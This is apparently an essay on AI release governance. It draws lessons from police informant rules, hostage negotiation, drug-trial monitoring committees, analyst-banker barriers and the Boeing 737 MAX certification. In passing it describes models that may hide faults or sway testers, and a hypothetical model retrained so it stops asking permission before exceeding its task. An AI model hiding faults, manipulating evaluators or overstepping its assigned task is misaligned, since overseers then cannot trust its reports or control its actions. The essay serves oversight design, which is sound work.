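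Yet the force also blamed the failure on limited information, telling the commission that nobody had "full visibility" of Gobbo's role and history. The New Daily (2019) reports that Simon Overland, who oversaw the force's crime investigations at the time, said the sterile corridor had kept him out of managing her and that his information came from his investigators. He said he didn't learn until the end of 2005 that the drug trafficker Tony Mokbel was one of her clients, although she had represented Mokbel for three years by then. He also said he never sought legal advice about using her.

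The commission accepted that weak governance had contributed, but didn't excuse senior officers who knew enough to act. A company that keeps its approvers away from a model runs a serious risk that, after a bad release, the testers will say they had no vote and the approvers will say nobody told them. Murphy wants someone in the specialist unit to be able to "join the dots" across informants and operations. A company with a strict barrier would need someone who could see both the full test record and what the approvers had received, and who had a duty to speak up if the two didn't match.

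### Negotiators don't command, and commanders don't negotiate

The New York Police Department pioneered modern hostage negotiation in the early 1970s. Police training has since adopted the maxim that negotiators don't command and commanders don't negotiate. One negotiator talks to the person inside, while a second listens and passes notes. A team leader keeps the commander informed. The commander also hears from the tactical team and decides whether to meet a demand or send officers in.

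The main reason for keeping the commander off the phone is to gain time. If a man demands a car within ten minutes, the negotiator can truthfully say that she has to ask, and he may be calmer by the time an answer comes. A commander on the phone would have to decide on the spot or make an obvious excuse.

The negotiator also can't be frightened or charmed into giving him the car, because she has no authority to provide it. If her superiors refuse, she can say she passed on his request, and he may get angry at them and keep talking to her. Finally, after six hours of building trust with him, she may be a poor judge of whether the police should storm the building. The commander also has to consider the hostages, the officers and the neighbours.

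A person under siege who knows that the negotiator can't make decisions may insist on talking to the commander. The commander also hears about the conversation secondhand and may not listen to the people who had it. No controlled study appears to have tested the rule that negotiators don't make the decisions. Trained teams generally follow it, so their success in ending sieges peacefully can't show how much the rule contributes.

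The 1993 siege near Waco, Texas, shows the danger of a commander discounting his negotiators. Over 51 days, FBI negotiators talked to the religious leader David Koresh and his followers, and 35 people came out. Seven of them left on 21 March. That night, the FBI played loud music at the building, and its tactical teams removed the group's vehicles. Only one more person left before the FBI's tear gas assault on 19 April, when a fire broke out and more than 70 people died.

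Gary Noesner, who coordinated the negotiators for the first half of the siege, argues in his memoir *Stalling for Time* (2010) that the commanders punished the group for cooperating. Alan Stone, a psychiatrist who reviewed the siege for the Justice Department, also criticised the commanders for disregarding the FBI's own behavioural experts. Edward Dennis, another of the department's reviewers, found the FBI's conduct reasonable. Koresh might have kept his remaining followers inside whatever the commanders did.

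The negotiators at Waco had a better sense than the commanders of which police actions made people leave. The commanders needed that knowledge, and they were in little danger of being persuaded by Koresh's arguments. In 1994 the FBI put its negotiators and tactical teams in a single group so that they would work together more closely, but it didn't put the negotiators in command. OpenAI made a similar change after the GPT-4o update by giving its testers more say.

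### How far an AI model resembles an informant

Moffett, Oxburgh and colleagues identify six factors in the research literature that are likely to affect how officers handle informants, including rapport, the informant's motives and the handler's personality. A handler needs rapport to get information, so a police force can't simply ban it. Rapport also matters with models, because a model's answers can depend on who is asking, as LaMDA's did.

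Informants and AI models can both disclose information selectively, but a model's reasons are harder to establish. Anyone who knew Whitey Bulger's business could see that he informed on the Mafia because they were his rivals. A model that doesn't mention a fault may be hiding it or may not know about it. The people who approve a release depend on the testers much as an authorising officer depends on an informant's handler. In Britain, an application to use an informant should include information that weakens the case for it, and a company could similarly require each test report to include the best evidence against release.

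The secrecy of the sterile corridor is harder to justify for a model. Police conceal informants' names because exposure can get them killed. Terrence Hodson, an informant for Victoria Police, and his wife were murdered in 2004 after a police report identifying him leaked. A model doesn't face that risk, so a company can give its approvers much more detail than an investigating officer receives.

Models are also much easier to cross-check than informants. A company can put the same question to a thousand fresh copies of a model, while an informant who is asked again remembers the first time. An approver who distrusts one tester's account can have another team run this test, whereas Sarhatt could only interview Bulger himself. But the copies may all share the same fault, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent witnesses.

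The informant rules are hard to apply to an AI model that so many people use. A police force can name each informant's handler, vet that person and eventually move them to another job. At a company like Anthropic, nearly everyone talks to the model and is in effect a handler, probably including the people who approve its release, whose role matches the authorising officer's.

The negotiators' rule is easier to apply on that scale because it limits what people can grant without requiring them to avoid the model. An engineer who can't give an agent internet access can't be talked into giving it, however long they have worked together. A colleague who sees the request and the reasons for it, but not the conversation, could decide instead. If thousands of requests arrived each day, that colleague might start approving them without reading them, so the company would have to settle routine cases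 in advance.

The comparison with a siege is weaker for a release vote. A commander can avoid talking to a hostage-taker for a few days, but an executive may have used earlier versions of the model for years. Delay also usually helps the police, because the hostage-taker gets tired and hungry. Delaying a release does not wear the model down, and it makes the people who built it and want to sell it impatient.

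## Clinical trials and investment research: barriers with recorded results

Police forces adopted their rules on informants and sieges largely after painful failures, and they have few figures on how well the rules work. Medicine and finance have better records of how well similar barriers work. In a clinical trial, the company that decides whether to continue usually doesn't know how well the treatment is working. At a bank, the staff who win business from companies are not allowed to influence the analysts who tell investors whether to buy those companies' shares.

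### A committee that sees the results but doesn't decide

In many drug trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo. Because a trial may last for years and the drug may be harming people, a data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians periodically compares the treatment groups using unblinded results. The committee then recommends that the sponsor, usually the company developing the drug, continue, change or stop the trial. The sponsor makes the final decision.

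*Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), draft guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, sets out who should see what. The draft would replace guidance from 2006. It isn't yet in effect, according to Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*. Sponsors don't have to follow the draft, and US rules require a data monitoring committee only for certain emergency trials in which patients can't give consent.

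| | What they see during the trial | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Independent statistician | Results by treatment group | Prepares the closed report; has no vote |
| Data monitoring committee | Open and closed reports | Recommends continuing, changing or stopping |
| Adjudicators | Individual cases, without the treatment | Decide whether, for example, a heart attack meets the trial's definition |
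| Sponsor | The open report and the recommendation | Decides |

The open report covers recruitment, dropouts and late data for all patients together. The closed report compares outcomes between the groups. Meetings are divided the same way, so the sponsor's staff can attend the open session, answer questions and then leave. Afterwards the data monitoring committee (DMC) may send them a single sentence: "The DMC recommends that the trial continue as designed." If the committee wants a change, it should give the sponsor only the data needed for a reasonable decision.

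The FDA gives four reasons for keeping the committee independent. The sponsor's interests can't influence the committee's advice, and the committee's greater objectivity makes the trial's conclusions more credible. A sponsor that hasn't seen the results can also change the trial without introducing bias. If another company reports that a similar drug damages kidneys, for example, the sponsor can exclude patients with kidney disease, and nobody can accuse it of removing them because they were doing badly on its own drug. Finally, not knowing the results may protect the sponsor from a conflict of interest.

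The argument about changing the trial also applies to AI. If a training team learns which safety tests a model is failing, it can train the model to pass those tests, and passing them is then weaker evidence that the model is safe. But the team also needs to know about faults so that it can fix them, whereas nobody modifies a drug halfway through a trial. The medical barrier also ends with the trial, when the sponsor sees the full results, so a rule that permanently kept test results from the people approving a model would go further than medicine does.

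The committee isn't completely independent, since the sponsor usually helps choose its members and pays them. The FDA wants members to have no other financial ties to the sponsor or its direct competitors, and advises against people with strong views on the treatment. But it warns that a rigid definition of independence could exclude the most knowledgeable researchers. An AI company would have the same problem if it barred everyone who had used a model from approving its release.

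Committees normally agree on their stopping rules in advance because repeated checks make false positives more likely. If a drug has no effect and statisticians test it at five evenly spaced points, using the usual 5% threshold each time, they have about a 14% chance of finding an apparent effect at least once. An AI developer that keeps testing new versions until one passes has a similar problem. The FDA also accepts weaker evidence for stopping a trial for harm than for success. This resembles the advice to discount testers' praise of a model and take their warnings seriously.

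### The leak that ended a trial

The Light trial shows what can happen when the sponsor learns too much. It tested Contrave, a weight-loss drug that combines naltrexone and bupropion, on 8,910 overweight or obese people at increased risk of heart disease. The FDA had put off approving the drug because it slightly raised blood pressure and heart rate. *Effect of Naltrexone-Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (Nissen, Wolski and colleagues, 2016) describes the two-stage plan that followed. An early analysis had to rule out a doubling of cardiovascular risk before the drug could go on sale. The full trial then had to rule out a 40% increase, and was to continue until 378 patients had had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular disease.

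The plan needed an exception to the usual barrier because somebody at the sponsor, Orexigen, had to put the early results in the application. A small team was supposed to receive the results and then have nothing more to do with the trial, and Orexigen's business leaders were not supposed to learn them. The committee released the results in November 2013. The blog of the medical journal NEJM (2015) reported that Orexigen shared them with more than 100 people inside and outside the company. AJMC's *From Contrave Saga, Renewed Faith in Trials Built on Trust* says the chief executive was one of them.

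The FDA approved Contrave in September 2014, but said that because of the breach it would not accept the trial as evidence for the second stage. It still encouraged Orexigen to finish the trial. On 3 March 2015, Orexigen disclosed a new patent containing the early results, which the FDA had asked it to keep confidential. Its shares rose 32% that day, according to Citeline's *Orexigen soars on CV data that FDA didn't want released*.

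The results showed a hazard ratio, which compares the rate of events in the two groups, of 0.59, so patients assigned to the drug appeared to have 41% less risk. Statisticians finished the next planned analysis on the day the shares jumped, and found that most of the apparent benefit had disappeared.

| Analysis | Events on placebo | Events on Contrave | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of planned events | 59 | 35 | 0.59 |
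| 50% of planned events | 102 | 90 | 0.88 |
| Final, at 64% | 124 | 119 | 0.95 |

After the early analysis, the placebo group had 65 further events and the Contrave group had 84 (the last row minus the first). Both that difference and much of the early benefit could easily be due to chance. Nissen and colleagues also found that the early difference in cardiovascular deaths came almost entirely from patients who had already stopped taking their pills, so the drug is unlikely to have caused it.

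In May 2015 the trial's academic leaders recommended stopping it, and the companies agreed. The academic leaders also published the second analysis because they feared people would take Contrave to protect their hearts. Steven Nissen led the trial and publicly criticised Orexigen, so his account is not neutral, but the table supports his main point.

The leak's effect on the trial itself is less clear. Two years after joining, only 27% of the Contrave group and 17% of the placebo group were still taking their pills, so relatively few patients could have changed their treatment because of the news. The larger loss was the answer to the second question. Nissen and colleagues estimated that getting it from a new trial would take at least three to four years.

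Orexigen had signed a confidentiality agreement, but later argued that its duty to investors to secure the patent mattered more, according to AJMC. An AI company preparing to sell shares could make the same argument about a favourable early safety result. Keeping such results from the people responsible for the share price would be safer than relying on their promise not to disclose them.

### Information that gets through anyway

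A data monitoring committee can reveal something about a trial's results by asking for more data. Cytel's *Regulatory Guidance on Patient-Centric DMC Risk-Benefit Assessments* points out that committees often receive data on a drug's benefits only if they ask for it, and the sponsor learns from the request that the committee is worried about safety. Cytel, which sells services for clinical trials, recommends giving every committee this data automatically. AI approvers who ask for transcripts only when a test worries them would alert the product team in the same way. Always sending them some transcripts would prevent this.

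A barrier also has to withstand pressure from well-meaning people in power. During RECOVERY, a large British trial of COVID-19 treatments, the national drug regulator asked the data monitoring committee several times to suspend recruitment or hand over unblinded figures on deaths. *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* explains that the committee followed the principle of not disclosing such figures, partly because a regulator who saw incomplete results might end a treatment arm too early. This was defensible because the committee itself was monitoring the deaths. An AI company could defend withholding its test results from a regulator only if someone equally independent had seen all of them.

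But secrecy between committees can endanger patients. If two trials test similar drugs and each has three unexplained deaths, each committee may have too little evidence to act alone. Chalmers, Altman and colleagues argue in *Data sharing among data monitoring committees and responsibilities to patients and science* (2013) that committees may need to seek other trials' unpublished results to protect participants.

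Few studies have measured how well these barriers work. *Sharing interim trial results by the Data Safety Monitoring Board* (Borg Debono, Mbuagbaw and Thabane, 2017) reviewed 162 sources on what such committees should tell other people. Of these, 129 gave their authors' opinions, 27 were guidelines and six were surveys. It can also be hard to tell whether a trial had a barrier. *The Adaptive designs CONSORT Extension (ACE) statement* cites two reviews of trials designed to change in response to early results. In these reviews, 52 of 68 trials and 151 of 251 trials, respectively, didn't report how they had limited bias during those early analyses.

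### Keeping bankers away from stock analysts

In the late 1990s, large banks employed analysts to rate companies' shares while their investment bankers competed to arrange share sales and mergers for the same companies. A "sell" rating could lose the bank a client. Regulators accused the banks of publishing optimistic research to win this business. Ten banks agreed in 2003 to pay $1.4 billion to settle (Agrawal and Chen, 2008, *Do Analysts’ Conflicts Matter?*), and two more settled in 2004.

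This settlement, known as the Global Settlement, also required the banks to put research and banking under separate managers and barred bankers from influencing analysts' pay. Bankers who wanted an analyst's opinion of a proposed deal had to ask through research managers or have a lawyer or compliance officer present, a practice known as chaperoning.

Rule 2241 took effect in 2015 and covers all the firms overseen by FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator (FINRA, 2015). It keeps many of the same restrictions. Bankers can't help set analysts' pay, and they can no longer review drafts of stock research at all (WilmerHale, 2015). Analysts and bankers may not investigate a company together before it has chosen the banks for a deal, according to JD Supra. Managers involved in investment banking can't set the research budget. However, the rule doesn't require a chaperone, according to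 CertFuel's licensing-exam guide, *Research-Analyst Conflicts, Information Barriers, and Compensation*. Firms write their own policies for managing contact between analysts and bankers.

In December 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission agreed to end the remaining special restrictions on the settling banks, subject to court approval. Commissioner Mark Uyeda called such requirements outdated and costly (Uyeda, 2025, *Statement On The Global Research Analyst Settlement*). Robert Cook, FINRA's chief executive, also supported the change because the rules for stock research had changed since 2003 (Cook, *Time to Move On*). Arthur Levitt, a former chairman of the commission, objected, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Directors Defend Expiration of Global Research Analyst Settlement*. If the court approves, researchers will be able to see whether these banks' ratings become more favourable to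 clients than other firms' ratings, which would help show what the stricter barrier had achieved.

In investment research, the barrier protects analysts who judge a company from bankers who want its business. The closest equivalent at an AI developer would keep the product team from editing safety reports or influencing evaluators' pay. Evaluators and approvers could still use the model.

### Fewer "buy" ratings and less information overall

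*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) examines how ratings changed after the settlement and related rules took effect. Optimistic ratings became rarer and more informative. Analysts whose bank did business with a company were no longer more likely to rate it optimistically. But they were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ratings, so the rules removed only part of the bias.

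Neutral and pessimistic ratings became more common and less informative, and ratings as a whole became less informative. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose researchers measure informativeness by how far the share price moves when a rating appears. Before the rules, 70 of every 100 ratings are "buy" and move the price by 1% on average, while the other 30 move it by 5%, so the overall average is 2.2%. After the rules, 45 are "buy" and all ratings move the price by 2%. A "buy" is now twice as informative as before, but the overall average has fallen to 2.0%.

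Before the rules, a pessimistic rating may have been informative because it was risky to issue. Investors could assume that an analyst who angered a client had a strong reason. Similarly, an AI company that makes it easier for testers to object to a release will probably receive more objections, and each one may be weaker evidence of a serious fault. The change could still be worthwhile, since missing a warning is often worse than heeding a weak one.

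The barrier may not fully explain either the drop in optimism or the loss of information. Madureira (2004), in *Conflicts of Interest, Regulations, and Stock Recommendations*, notes that new rules for every brokerage arrived at about the same time as the settlement, which covered only the largest. The collapse of technology shares had also given analysts good reason to be less optimistic. Another likely cause of the loss of information is that many brokerages switched from five possible ratings to three. An analyst who had used "strong buy" for a few favourites now had to give them the same "buy" as everything else she liked, which would have lost information even without the barrier.

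Analysts partly got around the problem by naming "top picks", the stocks they believed in most. In *Are Analyst “Top Picks” Informative?*, Birru, Gokkaya and colleagues (2024) found that a portfolio of these stocks earned 17.6% a year more than expected, and that top picks were more valuable to investors than ordinary "buy" ratings. An earlier summary of the research for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2020) describes 3,563 top picks from 113 brokerages between 1999 and 2016. The practice spread mostly among firms with three ratings, which supports the idea that the coarser scale had left investors worse off.

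Some of the old bias may have returned with the new label. The working paper *Who Benefits from Analyst “Top Picks”?* found that top picks were more likely to be clients of the bank. They were still more valuable on average, but the bad ones were more likely to reflect the firm's strategic aims. Large institutions, unlike ordinary investors, could tell good picks from bad ones.

If investors already recognise and discount biased advice, a barrier prevents less harm than you would expect from the number of inflated ratings. Agrawal and Chen found that analysts with larger conflicts of interest gave more optimistic ratings, but that the market largely allowed for this. An AI company's executives may be able to discount a product manager's enthusiasm in the same way. They would find it harder to discount a model's influence on a tester, because they and the tester may both have missed it.

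### What an AI developer would have to record

Researchers could measure bias in stock ratings because many analysts rate the same company, only some of them work for banks that want the company's business, and the share price later provides a rough check on the ratings. A release committee usually produces one verdict, and if it refuses a release, nobody learns what would have happened. To measure all three effects of a barrier, a developer would need to record information that ordinary minutes leave out.

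| Effect | Evidence from medicine and finance | What the developer would record |
|---|---|---|
| Bias removed | Whether doing business with a company still makes an optimistic rating more likely | Each reviewer's private verdict, hours with the model, part in building it and shares owned |
| Information lost | How informative ratings are before and after the rules | Everything the testers knew at the time of the vote, and everything the approvers received |
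| Leakage | More than 100 people with access to Light's early results | Who was allowed to see each result, who saw it and when |

To measure bias, the company could compare verdicts on the same model version from reviewers who had used it and reviewers who hadn't. People who choose to use a model a lot may already like it, so the company should randomly assign reviewers either to use it for two weeks or only to read the file. If 70% of the users and 50% of the others recommended release, the company would need about 93 verdicts from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With ten reviewers in each group, that means about ten versions, and probably more because people judging the same version tend to agree. OpenAI took about a year to release five major updates to GPT-4o, so the test would take at least two years with public releases alone, but less time with internal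 versions.

A barrier may lower the approval rate by making reviewers more cautious rather than less biased. To check, the company could give reviewers some versions with known faults, such as the models Anthropic deliberately trained to be misaligned, and others that had already performed well in long use. Less biased reviewers should reject more of the faulty versions without rejecting many more of the good ones.

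To measure lost information, the company needs a second panel that reads everything and casts votes that don't affect the release. Suppose the two panels disagree about four versions out of 20, and later evidence supports the fully informed panel in three cases and the shielded approvers in one. The barrier would have caused three mistakes and prevented one. These numbers are too small to prove much, but the company could learn from the three cases which facts the approvers had missed. When a fault appears after release, the company should also check whether a tester had written it down before the vote and, if so, who left it out of the file.

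To check for leaks, the company could compare the access log with the list of people allowed to see each result. Logs don't record conversations, so it could also ask approvers before each vote to guess whether the testers' withheld opinion was favourable. For the same reason, medical researchers sometimes ask patients to guess which treatment they are taking. An approver guessing at random would have only about a 2% chance of getting at least 15 out of 20 right. But approvers might work out the answer from test scores they are allowed to see, so the company would need to give the same file to outsiders and compare their guesses with the approvers'.

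Testers may also invent their own equivalent of an analyst's "top pick". If the official form allows only "pass", "fail" and "more tests", a tester who is very impressed by a model will look for another way to say so, perhaps by phoning an approver. The company could add a box to the form for the tester's level of confidence, keep the answers, and later compare them with how the models behaved.

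## The Boeing 737 MAX: an approval made without a key fact

In American aviation, manufacturers pay many of the people who certify their aircraft, whereas bankers may not help set the pay of the analysts who rate their clients' shares. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new airliner, but it lets some of the manufacturer's employees do part of that work on its behalf.

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board. Before both crashes, a new flight-control function repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed had not known that the function could operate at low speed.

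### Employees with two duties

*FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process*, a pre-crash audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general, explains that the FAA created its current delegation programme in 2005 to standardise how it oversees the companies involved. The audit also warns that the FAA had no thorough way to work out how many people this oversight required.

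After the crashes, the FAA asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the MAX. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that Boeing had about 1,500 people in its delegated organisation, while the FAA office supervising them had 45, including 24 engineers. The FAA at first let Boeing's organisation accept about 40% of the project's certification plans, and later let it accept more. The reviewers thought the FAA had been too little involved to judge Boeing's work independently, though they did not object to delegation itself, which most countries use.

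A delegated employee is paid by Boeing but must act for the FAA when certifying a design. If she sends back an inadequate test report, she does her duty to the FAA but delays her employer's aircraft. Boeing's procedures also made it hard for her to get help, because she had to try to resolve a problem inside the company first. She could contact FAA engineers directly only to understand a documented method of showing compliance, and then had to give Boeing's organisation a summary of the conversation.

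*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes one such conflict. In 2013 Boeing employees worried that presenting the new function as new might lead to "greater certification and training impact". They planned to use its name internally but describe it to outsiders as an addition to an older system called speed trim. They asked a delegated employee, who was supposed to represent the FAA, whether this was acceptable, and the employee agreed. The description was technically accurate, so the employee may have seen nothing wrong with it, but its stated purpose was to avoid extra work for Boeing.

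### How the function changed

The 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, which made its nose pitch up in a sharp, high-speed turn that is flown in tests but not expected in passenger service. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this. MCAS moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down, without a command from the pilots. At first it could activate only between about Mach 0.6 and 0.8, or 60–80% of the speed of sound. Flight tests then revealed unacceptable behaviour near a stall, when the wings start to lose lift, so Boeing extended MCAS down to about Mach 0.2, which allowed it to activate soon after take-off.

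One FAA group judged whether the aircraft was airworthy, and a separate one, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, set the minimum training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Boeing wanted the Evaluation Group to require no more than Level B training, which a pilot could complete on a tablet in a few hours, whereas Level D generally meant time in a full-flight simulator. Boeing estimated that avoiding simulator training saved it $243.6 million.

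Most of these dates come from the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), in which Boeing admitted the facts and prosecutors suspended a fraud conspiracy charge. The others come from the House report and the technical review.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2015 | Boeing tells the training group that MCAS activates only in high-speed turns |
| Early 2016 | Boeing adds low speeds to MCAS and, at about the same time, asks the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |
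| 16 August 2016 | The training group provisionally grants Level B |
| 15 November 2016 | Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX discovers the low-speed operation in a simulator |
| 22 November 2016 | He proposes that the training group delete MCAS from its draft report |
| 17 January 2017 | He reminds the group to delete it |
| 8 March 2017 | The FAA certifies the aircraft |
| 5 July 2017 | The training group publishes its report, with Level B and no mention of MCAS |
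| 29 October 2018 | A Lion Air 737 MAX crashes, and the training group then learns about the low-speed operation |

The provisional approval assumed "no significant systems changes to the airplane". Boeing had already made one.

### Where the fact was lost

Boeing's engineers knew that MCAS operated at low speed because they had made the change. According to the Department of Justice, Boeing also told the FAA staff who judged airworthiness. But Boeing's technical pilots, who were responsible for keeping the FAA's training group informed, didn't know at first. The information therefore failed to pass between departments at Boeing and between the two FAA groups, which had different staff and managers.

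This could have happened even if nobody had hidden anything. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that information about MCAS was scattered across many documents and reached "disconnected groups". Boeing didn't update some of its certification documents to describe the low-speed operation, and it stopped updating the safety assessment after an earlier version of the MCAS software because it considered high speed the critical case. Separating the two FAA decisions may have made the problem worse, since the pilots who worked on certification and those who worked on training each lacked some of the other group's knowledge.

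After making this discovery, the chief technical pilot wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied, "it wasn't a lie, no one told us that was the case". A senior engineer confirmed that MCAS could activate outside high-speed turns. Soon afterwards, an employee of the training group asked the chief technical pilot about his simulator session, and he didn't mention what he had found. He and his colleague had nearly eight months to correct the group's mistake before it published its report.

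Boeing admitted that the two men deliberately withheld the fact to protect the Level B decision. In 2014 the chief technical pilot was already worried about the future costs of losing it, and he wrote that the blame would be "thrown squarely on my shoulders". Five days before the simulator session, he warned colleagues that telling regulators about a different change would be a "huge threat" to the training decision. However, he did not make the admission himself, and a Texas jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

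The sources disagree about how far the problem extended beyond these two men. The Department of Justice concluded that the misconduct wasn't pervasive and that senior management hadn't facilitated it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure saw a longer effort to play down MCAS, starting with the 2013 plan. Boeing replied that its employees had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and described it as new. This could well be true, but the training group, which already knew that MCAS existed, didn't know that it could operate at low speeds.

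Accounts of what the airworthiness staff knew also seem to conflict. Prosecutors say Boeing told the staff about the expansion, while the technical reviewers say the certification documents wouldn't have made key details of MCAS clear. Both could be right if Boeing explained the change in a briefing but never put it in the documents. The reviewers couldn't see what was said in the briefings.

### Whether the fact would have saved the aircraft

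If the training group had known, it might have required simulator training or put MCAS in the manuals, which could have helped. On both crash flights, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly, more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight. The Lion Air aircraft had developed the same fault the day before, but a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to switch off electrical power to the tail surface, and they landed safely.

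But information alone may not have been enough. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for this kind of failure to their manuals, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash still happened four months later. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within four seconds. At 0.27 degrees per second, the tail surface would move only about 1.1 degrees in that time. Boeing also assumed that the crew would correct the aircraft after each activation, so it treated repeated activations as no worse than one. The technical reviewers believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

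The rules for modified aircraft made the sensor easy to overlook because they directed attention to the parts that had changed and the parts those changes affected. The sensor was the same as on the previous 737, but MCAS now depended on it, so the same sensor fault had a new and much more dangerous effect.

### Pressure on delegated employees and the 2020 act

In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the delegated Boeing employees who responded said they felt "undue pressure" from management to decide in the company's interest, according to a September 2020 statement from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. This doesn't show that they gave in to the pressure, but the figure is high for people whose job includes saying no to their employer. The technical reviewers also found signs of undue pressure, and the FAA's own interviews had led to a formal finding. In a July 2020 letter,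 the committee noted that the FAA had opened two investigations into Boeing's delegated organisation, which Bloomberg News reported were about undue pressure.

Pressure of this kind can't fully explain the training decision, because the FAA's own staff, not Boeing's employees, set the training level. Even if the FAA had taken back every certification task from Boeing's employees, its training group would still have depended on Boeing's technical pilots for information.

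The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 addressed both problems. It requires manufacturers to give the FAA details of any system that can act on an aircraft's flight controls without a crew command, and to report later changes that would materially alter what they submitted. The FAA must also approve individual delegated employees, and the act bars their managers from interfering in their certification work. According to FAA testimony, Congress has since extended several of the act's provisions and added annual training for delegated employees.

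The evidence on whether this has worked is limited and not very encouraging. An expert panel required by the act reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had made it harder to retaliate against delegated employees, but that managers could still do so through decisions on pay and furloughs. Later that year, an audit by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2024) found that the FAA "continues to face challenges" in dealing with allegations of undue pressure at Boeing. The audit covered manufacturing, so it is weak evidence about how the company certifies designs. No published audit appears to have tested whether manufacturers now report design changes promptly.

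The Department of Justice also determined that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement by failing to set up an adequate compliance and ethics programme. After the crashes, Boeing had changed its reporting lines so that its engineers and technical pilots answered to the chief engineer instead of the business units, but prosecutors evidently thought that wasn't enough.

### A model retrained after its evaluation

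The training group didn't work for Boeing and could require more training. An independent approval like this fails when the approver relies on the applicant for facts and nobody tells the approver that the product has changed since the review.

An AI company could easily make the same mistake. Suppose evaluators test a model on 1 June and find that it asks permission before going beyond its assigned task. On 10 June, engineers retrain it to finish long jobs more reliably, and it stops asking. They tell their manager, who considers this a routine improvement. The evaluators have moved on to another model. On 20 June, the chief executive reads the evaluators' report, which accurately describes the model before retraining, and approves the retrained version.

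Even careful people will fail to report some changes this way. If news of a change must pass from an engineer to an evaluator, then to the report's author, then to the approver, and each of the first three people passes it on 95% of the time, the approver learns of about 86% of changes. If there are 20 important changes between the evaluation and the release, the approver has about a 5% chance of learning of them all.

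A company can rely less on memory by approving an exact version of the model. A program can compute a short code from the model's files, and this code changes whenever the weights do. The release system can then refuse any model whose code doesn't match the approved one. This check would have caught the retraining on 10 June, but it would miss a company giving the same model internet access or new tools. The MCAS change was closer to that second case, because Boeing allowed an existing function to act in more situations. The approval should therefore also list the model's tools, permissions, standing instructions and safeguards.

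The team that makes a change shouldn't be the only one to decide whether it requires new tests. Boeing's engineers judged that extending MCAS to low speeds didn't require a new safety assessment. Anthropic does a separate analysis of a release when a model's capability has grown significantly, but that trigger could miss retraining that only makes a model less cautious.

The technical reviewers recommended telling the FAA's training group about every difference between two related aircraft, even those the engineers considered unimportant for safety. For an AI model, that could mean a list of hundreds of small changes, which an approver might not read at all. It would be more practical to give evaluators the complete list and rerun a fixed set of tests on the final version. Evaluators with access to the company's training records could also check the list themselves.

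A ban on approvers using the model would remove another way to catch a missed change. Boeing's chief technical pilot learned about the low-speed operation by flying the simulator, after his colleagues failed to tell him. A chief executive who gave the final version a long task might notice that it no longer asked for permission. If she tried the 1 June version instead, she would only become more confident in the outdated report.
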